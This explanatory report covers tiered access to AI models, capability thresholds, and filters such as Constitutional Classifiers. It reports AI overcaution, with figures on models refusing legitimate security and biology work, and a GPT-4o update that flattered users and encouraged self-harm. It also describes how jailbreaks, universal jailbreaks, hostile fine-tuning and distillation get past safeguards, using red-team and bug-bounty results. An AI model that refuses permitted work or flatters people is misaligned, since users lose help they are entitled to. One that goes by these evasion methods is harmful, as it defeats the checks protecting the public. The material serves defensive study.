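# Tiered access to AI capabilities: restricting what users can do with a model, and controlling who can train one

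## What model users, fine-tuners and weight holders can each do

Tiered access means giving some people more of an AI model's capabilities than others. A company might let anyone ask its model to explain a piece of code, let only customers whose identity it has checked ask for a working attack on that code, and let nobody outside the company copy the model. The reason for these tiers is that many abilities of large AI models are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful work. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing it and breaking into it, and requests for the two purposes can be worded identically.

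A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little over an enormous quantity of text. Inference is using the finished model. The computer combines an input with the weights to produce an answer, and the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights. If a company keeps the file on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, its customers can be inference-only users, who use the model without accessing or changing the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the file is a weight holder and no longer needs the company to use the model.

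Suppose a company has trained a model, Finder, that finds security flaws in a program's source code and, on request, writes an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. Three parties want it: a novice who knows nothing about security and has a grudge against a former employer, a security firm that companies pay to attack their systems and report what it finds, and a criminal group with good engineers and its own servers.

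### Six levels of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, places ways of sharing a model on a scale, from models that nobody outside the developer can access to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. For someone choosing safeguards, it is more useful to divide access slightly differently, by what each person can change, what the provider (the company that runs the model) can see, and what the provider can later take back.

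| Level | What the person can change | What the provider can see | What the provider can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The wording of requests | Requests, answers, the account | The account, a feature, the whole model |
| Programming interface | Also standing instructions, connected software and volume | Requests and answers, while its logs last; the customer, but often not the customer's users | The same |
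| Interface with fewer refusals | The same inputs, with more of them answered | The same, usually with better knowledge of who is asking | The extra permission alone, or the account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The model's behaviour, through training data | The training data and later requests | The tuned copy |
| Possession of the weights | Everything about the copy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Means to train a new model | Everything, from the choice of data onwards | Nothing | Only access to its own models |

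The novice starts by using Finder through a chat window. Finder may refuse his request because its training included examples of refusing, or the exchange may be stopped by a deployment filter, a separate check that the provider runs on requests, answers or accounts. Either way, the provider can see the conversation and can close the account, withdraw a feature for everyone or replace the model overnight. But revoking access, at this level or any other, can't take back an answer already given. If Finder has already given the novice a working exploit, closing his account only prevents the next one.

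A programming interface, or API, lets the customer's software send requests instead of a person typing them. The security firm can write standing instructions for Finder, connect it to its own scanning tools and work through ten thousand files in a night. It still cannot access the weights. The provider sees the firm's requests but often cannot see who is making them, since the firm may build a product on Finder and have users of its own.

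How much the provider sees also depends on how long it keeps records. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, states in its documentation that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default, and that customers need its approval to keep their content out of them. This retention is a real drawback for a firm that handles a client's unreleased source code. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing checks compatible with an exemption examine each interaction separately, so they can miss dangers that appear only over a series of interactions.

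Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system to spot patterns across interactions and send the company only a narrow warning signal. Anthropic had instead required business customers of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. Only early customers had OpenAI's system, so it was too early to tell whether it catches as much as stored logs would.

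The firm will soon run into refusals, because its staff prove that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit. The provider can offer the firm an interface that refuses less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. They may query a version without refusals or filters, since safeguards can make a model look less able than it is. They still see only inputs and outputs, so the provider can relax refusals a great deal without revealing the model's internals. The paper also notes that a dishonest evaluator could use such a version for a cyberattack, and suggests accounts that expire automatically and records of who did what. A security firm would get similar access through a verified-access program, after the provider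 checks who it is. If the provider grows suspicious, it can withdraw the extra permission that day and leave the firm its ordinary account.

Hosted fine-tuning does change the weights. The firm uploads a few thousand of its old reports, the provider trains a copy of Finder on them on its own servers, and the firm sends requests to that copy without receiving it. The model's tendency to refuse requests also depends on its weights, so fine-tuning can weaken it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe, sometimes even when the training data was harmless. Several of these experiments used providers' own fine-tuning services. Even so, the provider can screen the data before training, keep its filters around the tuned copy, and delete the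 copy if it turns out badly.

A provider loses control over how a model is used once others have its weights. Suppose it publishes Finder as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The group runs a copy on its own servers without the filters, retrains it until it stops refusing, and passes the result to whoever pays. Nobody outside the group sees the requests. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show how this limits a provider's ability to undo mistakes. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but anyone who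 already has a copy keeps it.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't let everyone run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running the strongest open-weight language models of early 2025 on one's own machines took 8 to 12 data-centre chips, at a price of more than $200,000 before servers and electricity. Renting was also an option, and some much smaller models ran on a personal computer. On those figures, the novice with a laptop gains little from the weights of a large Finder, while the group gains full use of them. A cautious provider might not rely on this barrier for long, because Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that somebody has already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. The novice doesn't have to do the retraining himself if the group or a hobbyist has already done it. The firm also has a legitimate use for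 the weights, because it can examine a client's code on its own machines without sending anything to anyone.

Someone who steals a model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model, except that the stolen model is probably more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

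Training a new model takes data, code, chips, and people who know how to use them. A group that has all of these can build whatever it likes, and Finder's provider won't see the new model or be able to switch it off. Few groups have them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Servers that can run Finder cost far less. A group can also train a model more cheaply by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another model. If the group distills Finder, the provider regains some influence because the group needs Finder's outputs. The provider can cap the number of requests per account, and if Finder never writes exploits for the group, its outputs will contain no exploits to train on.

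### Hidden and absent capabilities

Refusals and filters only hide a capability. They keep Finder's exploits from reaching the user, but its weights still hold whatever allows it to write them. A model may also lack the capability, for example because its developer removed documents on the subject before training (data filtering). The novice gets an equally useless answer from both models and may not be able to tell them apart. A little further training may be enough to restore a hidden capability, but adding a missing one takes more work because somebody has to find the material and teach it to the model.

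Hiding a capability can be enough to keep it from inference-only users, but not always. Every request passes through the provider's servers, so a novice must get around the safeguards while the provider watches, with a limited number of attempts and an account he can lose. When someone finds a way through, the provider can close it for everybody. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that attackers succeed at a high rate, and describes a single crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each producing behaviour that broke the developer's own policy. The provider can hope that harmful answers will be rare enough, and that it will notice attacks soon enough, to make them not worth much to the attacker.

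None of this applies to the group with its own copy. It can run the model without the filters. Removing refusals takes retraining, but the group can try as often as it likes without interruption, and it only has to succeed once. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has repeatedly undone leading safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The same is true of unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability. Unlearning has so far mostly hidden such knowledge and abilities rather than removed them. The best defences lasted several hundred steps when people other than their inventors tested them.

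According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. But Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle may be getting suitable training data, and it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. They also cite an experiment in which a model with no training on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer.

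Filtering is also difficult for Finder because the knowledge needed to write an exploit overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to repair the flaw. Casper and colleagues list this pairing of attack and defence as an open question for data filtering. A Finder without the capability would be of little use to the security firm, and checking the firm's identity would not supply what is missing. If the capability is hidden rather than removed, the developer can open it to some people and keep it from others.

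### From structured access to two strategies

Developers began tiering access to their models before there was a theory of how to do it. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms. In 2020 it kept the weights of the successor, GPT-3, private and offered the model to approved users through an API.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) gave this second approach its name. Shevlane argues that a model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without having the file. Sharing only part of the information works badly, because the user ends up knowing either too little to use the model or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code for producing text because they were concerned about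 offensive output. Users could find substitutes for the missing code online. Offering the model as a tool gives the developer finer control over how people use it. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. The use controls depend on the others, because someone who takes the weights can run the model without Finder's filters.

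*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman based the levels on releases from 2018 to 2022. Her main point was that greater openness lets more outsiders study and audit a system but makes its risks harder to control. Intermediate levels could also be unstable. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

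Shevlane's division still describes the two strategies open to a developer. It can restrict what inference-only users can do, through filters, verification and separate versions of a model, or it can control who may fine-tune a model, hold its weights or train a new one. The technical problems differ enough that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists modification-resistant models and the authorization of dual-use capabilities at inference time as separate research areas. A developer can also combine the strategies. Finder's provider might keep the full model on its own servers, filter the novice's requests, allow the security firm to request exploits and screen the firm's fine-tuning data. It could also publish the weights of a version that never learned to write exploits.

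## Deciding which capabilities to restrict, and from whom

Developers choose which capabilities to restrict by working backwards from a harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's procedure. Staff work out how a particular kind of attacker could do severe damage with a model's help, which capabilities the model would need, and which test scores would show that it has them. They then test the model without safeguards, and add safeguards if it reaches those scores.

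OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions that a capability must meet before the company tracks it closely. The capability must be measurable and must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and it must not have been possible at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these conditions. The novice's attack on his former employer is far too small to meet them, and OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its ordinary safeguards.

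Each area has two levels. A High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the model needs safeguards before release. A Critical capability creates an unprecedented danger, and the model needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic has two similar levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives the current definitions.

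| Level | What a model at this level can do | 2026 models placed there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Astra |
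| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists | None |

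### How firm the thresholds are

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. In August, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol as High, it warned that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These are OpenAI's own tests, but a working exploit is fairly strong evidence.

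The High level is less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the level's wording is vague and requires automation, although a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. In a later post, OpenAI described High more loosely, as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. By that description, Finder would probably count as High once it made the criminal group much faster.

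Companies can also change their thresholds, or what they do when a model reaches them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and then judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

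Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the new wording concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it looks like a higher bar, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a specialist of that level.

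Anthropic says it can't tell with full confidence whether its models reach CB-1, so it treats them as if they do. Its judgements about CB-2 depend heavily on experts. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, or slightly better, yet Anthropic considers it the weaker model for this purpose. One reason is an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. Opus 5 produced 17 in one run and none in the other. The experiment is useful evidence of how the models handle a long project, but it included only three runs.

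A model below CB-2 can still face further restrictions. Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub that Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that these safeguards also limit dual-use research. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower safeguards of Opus 5.

### Novices, criminals, well-funded groups and states

Some of these thresholds specify an adversary. OpenAI's High level for biology and CB-1 are both about novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and CB-2 is about a well-resourced team. OpenAI's cyber levels don't specify one. Its High cyber level is about the scale of attacks, which may matter most to criminals who already know how to carry them out.

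Someone choosing safeguards can usefully distinguish four kinds of adversary. A novice has a motive but lacks the skill and equipment. A skilled criminal can use an exploit and may know how to retrain an open-weight model on rented chips. A well-funded group, like the one that wants Finder, has engineers and servers, and can collect a model's outputs on a large scale for distillation. A state can do all of this, train its own models, and try to steal weights through spies or bribed employees.

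Whether someone is an inference-only user depends on the model as well as the person. If Finder's provider keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, a state, like the novice, is an inference-only user of Finder unless it steals the weights.

The users in Anthropic's report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 included criminals, spyware vendors, Iranian propaganda institutions and accounts aligned with a Chinese municipal security service, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Some of these organizations could presumably have run an open-weight model themselves, but they used Claude.

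Stronger adversaries have options the novice lacks when the provider cuts them off. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes another case from the same report, a covert, industrial-scale distillation campaign, which was the only case that involved the newest Claude models. On theft, the version history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) records that in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from what its security standard had to withstand. A provider that relies on filters to stop a state is therefore also relying on that state not to have recruited one of the provider's employees.

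### The argument from the novice

A simple argument for concentrating on inference is that novices gain the most from a model, because they start out knowing the least, and they can't fine-tune away its safeguards. Restricting inference should therefore prevent most of the harm that a model adds, and the provider can put less effort into controlling who trains what.

The best experiment on what novices gain from AI models is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of work in a real laboratory. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual deployment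 filters.

The participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

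The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A null result from a trial like this is weak reassurance, though it does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for those models and users.

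There were also signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

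No experts took part in the trial, so it can't show whether novices gain more than experts. But the results suggest why novices might gain less. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can reject a bad suggestion and ask a better question. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching.

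All the models in the trial date from August 2025 or earlier, and later ones are stronger. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.221. But Hong and colleagues had also picked their models for high scores on biology tests, and those scores didn't carry over to lab work. Newer models may help novices more, but it would take another trial to find out how much.

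Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models suggest that they help experts more than novices. The company judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited, though uncertain, help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 for Anthropic found that users without expertise in the subject did not notice its scientific errors.

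The misuse report describes five cases with a possible link to biological weapons, all involving working scientists. Anthropic couldn't establish that any of them intended harm. The cases show that skilled people want this kind of help, but Anthropic picked the most notable ones it had found, so they don't show that novices seek it less often. According to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης για την έρευνα βιολογικών*, a Greek news report, the safeguards on older Claude models aimed mainly to stop novices from reproducing known weapons. Anthropic considered those models too weak to help a skilled user with dangerous research, and says it can't give the same assurance about its current ones.

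The premise may hold better in cyber. A model at OpenAI's Critical level can carry out an attack from a general goal, so the user needs almost no skill. If Finder reaches that level, the novice gains almost everything the group's engineers know, while the engineers mainly save time. He also doesn't have to learn a hand technique. This is an inference from OpenAI's definition, not a measurement.

### Whether a novice can fine-tune

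The assumption that novices can't fine-tune a model was safer when the work took expertise. Casper and colleagues pointed out that the computing is already cheap. Novices lack the knowledge of how to set up the training and what to train on, but an AI agent (a model that writes and runs code over many steps) could supply some of it.

Anthropic has tested how well Opus 5 can train a model. Opus 5 had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would still assemble. In one version of the test, it trained its own small biology model to make the predictions, with one data-centre chip, a clean public dataset, 24 hours and no internet access. It noticed and corrected for potentially misleading data, and it did at least as well as Mythos 5.

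The test shows that an agent can run a training job without an engineer operating it. But Anthropic supplied the data, the chip and the instructions, and no novice took part. Training a small model on protein sequences is also a different task from retraining a large language model until it stops refusing requests. The test therefore weakens the assumption that novices can't fine-tune models, but it doesn't show that they can.

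A novice who uses a fine-tuning service does not have to rent chips, but the service's provider can inspect the uploads. If the novice asks a hosted agent for help instead, the agent's provider can refuse to help remove another model's safeguards. Both obstacles can be overcome, but how many novices would manage it is unknown.

A novice may not need to fine-tune anything if he can download a model that somebody else has already retrained. For now, this mostly gives him capabilities behind the frontier, because open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones. Finder's provider should therefore consider what a novice can download today as well as whether he could retrain a model himself.

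### Whether most of the harm comes from novices

Even if novices gained the most and couldn't fine-tune, the conclusion would follow only if they also caused most of the added harm. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of a successful attack from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and a well-funded group's chance from 10% to 20%. The novice will still almost certainly fail despite a hundredfold gain, while the group becomes much more dangerous even though its chance only doubles. But there are far more novices than well-funded groups, so either could account for most of the added harm, depending on how much damage each novice or group could do.

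The argument for inference restrictions is stronger if it doesn't depend on stopping novices. The restrictions are worth having because nearly everyone who wants to use the strongest closed models has to go through the provider, including scientists and officials who could retrain a weaker one. That is why Anthropic could ban the five scientists' accounts. But filters designed for novices may miss a specialist. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported that the people behind the biology cases had hidden the purpose of their work to get past the checks. And a provider that expects a well-funded group or a state to try to steal or copy its model can't spend less on protecting the weights or detecting distillation just because its filters stop beginners.

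### What the same restriction costs in cyber and in biology

How much harm a restriction does depends on who else wants the capability. In cybersecurity, over-refusal can cause some of the harm that the restriction is meant to prevent. If Finder's provider blocks exploits for everyone, the security firm cannot prove to clients that their flaws are real, and some of those flaws will stay open to attackers who have other tools.

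Restrictions already block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that the leading models were refusing a large share of many defenders' requests. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is for vetted defenders, answered 95%. Anyone who can't pass the vetting loses almost all of that help. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks not directly related to security.

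A provider can burden legitimate users less by restricting a narrower capability. Opus 5 lets every user look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship it. Anthropic reasons that attackers more often work on compiled programs, while defenders usually have the source. Under this rule, the security firm could search its clients' code without special permission. The rule is only a rough guide to intent, because much source code is public and the criminal group can read it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the same policy, with a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works to block fewer harmless requests.

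In biology, almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for help making a known weapon, so even a strict filter inconveniences few people if it blocks only those requests. It inconveniences more people as it reaches further into ordinary research. One of the five cases in the misuse report was a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work could lead to a better vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic blocked the request partly because a military research institute was to carry out the work, but the wording of a request won't always reveal who will do the work.

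Claude Fable 5's restrictions originally covered more of biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. These still hinder vaccine researchers about as much as cyber restrictions hinder security testers, but they affect fewer people.

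The possible damage also differs between cyber and biological misuse. The commentary on OpenAI's framework argues that misuse through an API is relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happens, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for cyber, where a software maker can often repair a flaw after the first attacks. The first serious misuse involving an infectious virus could be a catastrophe, and withdrawing the model wouldn't stop the virus from spreading. That is a good reason to tolerate more over-refusal in virology than in code security.

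## Filtering requests and answers

Suppose the novice asks Finder for a working exploit against his former employer's website. Three safeguards can stop the answer before he has read it all: the model's training, a filter on his request and a filter on the answer. A fourth safeguard, a review of his account's activity over days or weeks, usually comes later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes similar layered safeguards against cyber misuse, with separate entries for safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and trust-based access.

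### What each layer sees

Refusal training takes place while the developer is still making the model. The developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests by itself. The model reads the whole conversation, so it can react to a grudge that the novice mentioned ten messages ago. But all of this context comes from the user, and Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that an adversary can easily make it up. If the novice says he is a security tester, Finder has no way to check. Some inputs, called jailbreaks, also get a model to answer requests that it would normally refuse.

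An input classifier is a separate model that reads the request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. It doesn't answer the user, and it is trained differently from the model that does, so a jailbreak has to get past both. The classifier can miss a request that looks harmless when the harm only becomes apparent in the answer.

An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can cut it off mid-sentence. An exploit in the answer still looks like an exploit however the novice words his request. But a classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that is clear only from the question. Filters also have to be fast, so they are often weaker than the model they guard. Wybitul notes that adversaries can take advantage of this gap.

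In account review, the provider looks for patterns. It learns more about the novice from forty blocked requests in one evening than from any one of them. But the review often happens after the user has already received some answers. It also relies on stored records, so it reveals little about a customer who is exempt from data retention and only part of the activity of someone who uses several accounts.

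### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medications and high-school chemistry. The permitted categories help the classifier learn where the harm begins, so that it doesn't block the whole subject.

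The researchers then use a model without refusal training to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they have a model generate further attacks. They also add harmless requests from contractors. They fine-tune a language model on all these examples to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again without waiting for real cases of misuse.

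After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate crosses a threshold. The classifier is trained to make this prediction from answers cut off at every possible point. Because the system can't undo a stop, one mistaken estimate above the threshold deprives the user of the rest of a harmless answer. The later part of training therefore scores the classifier on its highest estimate so far, which makes one confident mistake anywhere in a harmless answer count heavily against it.

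### Testing the first version

The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful requests in a field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because a technique that works on one step will probably work on the rest.

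The first test was a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400 hours. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

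None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. A software error made one report seem completely successful by letting participants read up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The researchers fixed the error and took it as a reason to test the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

A sample of the testers' prompts gives a rough idea of how much each safeguard helped. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier as well, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% figure is low, probably because the testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards.

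This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, many more permitted categories and new thresholds. They tested it on automatically generated attacks, including kinds absent from its training data. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of the attacks, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this increase as not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

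A score against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how long a filter will hold up against people who keep trying. In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

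### A cheaper successor

Later tests showed that the first design could miss harm that was visible only when the question and answer were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer alongside the conversation that led to it. The change more than halved the rate at which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

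To reduce the compute needed, the researchers split the filtering into two stages. The first stage uses little compute, checks every exchange, and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. If the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the user gets a second check instead of a refusal, so the provider can make the first stage very sensitive.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a small Claude model, and the system combines the two scores:

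final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination beats either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
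| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the table above, the first-generation design has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so much of that drop may come from changes other than the new design, such as different thresholds.

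The gain in robustness is also less certain than it looks. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the first generation's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. Bounty hunters can also miss universal jailbreaks. They found none in the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

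An attack that gets past the filters may also make the answers worse. On a test of advanced science questions, one attack on the first generation of filters cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Worse answers hurt novices most. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find techniques that degrade the answers less.

### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate filter is usually wrong when it flags something, because harmful requests are rare. In an example with invented numbers, Finder receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

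- Harmful requests flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000
- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 50,095 ≈ 0.2%

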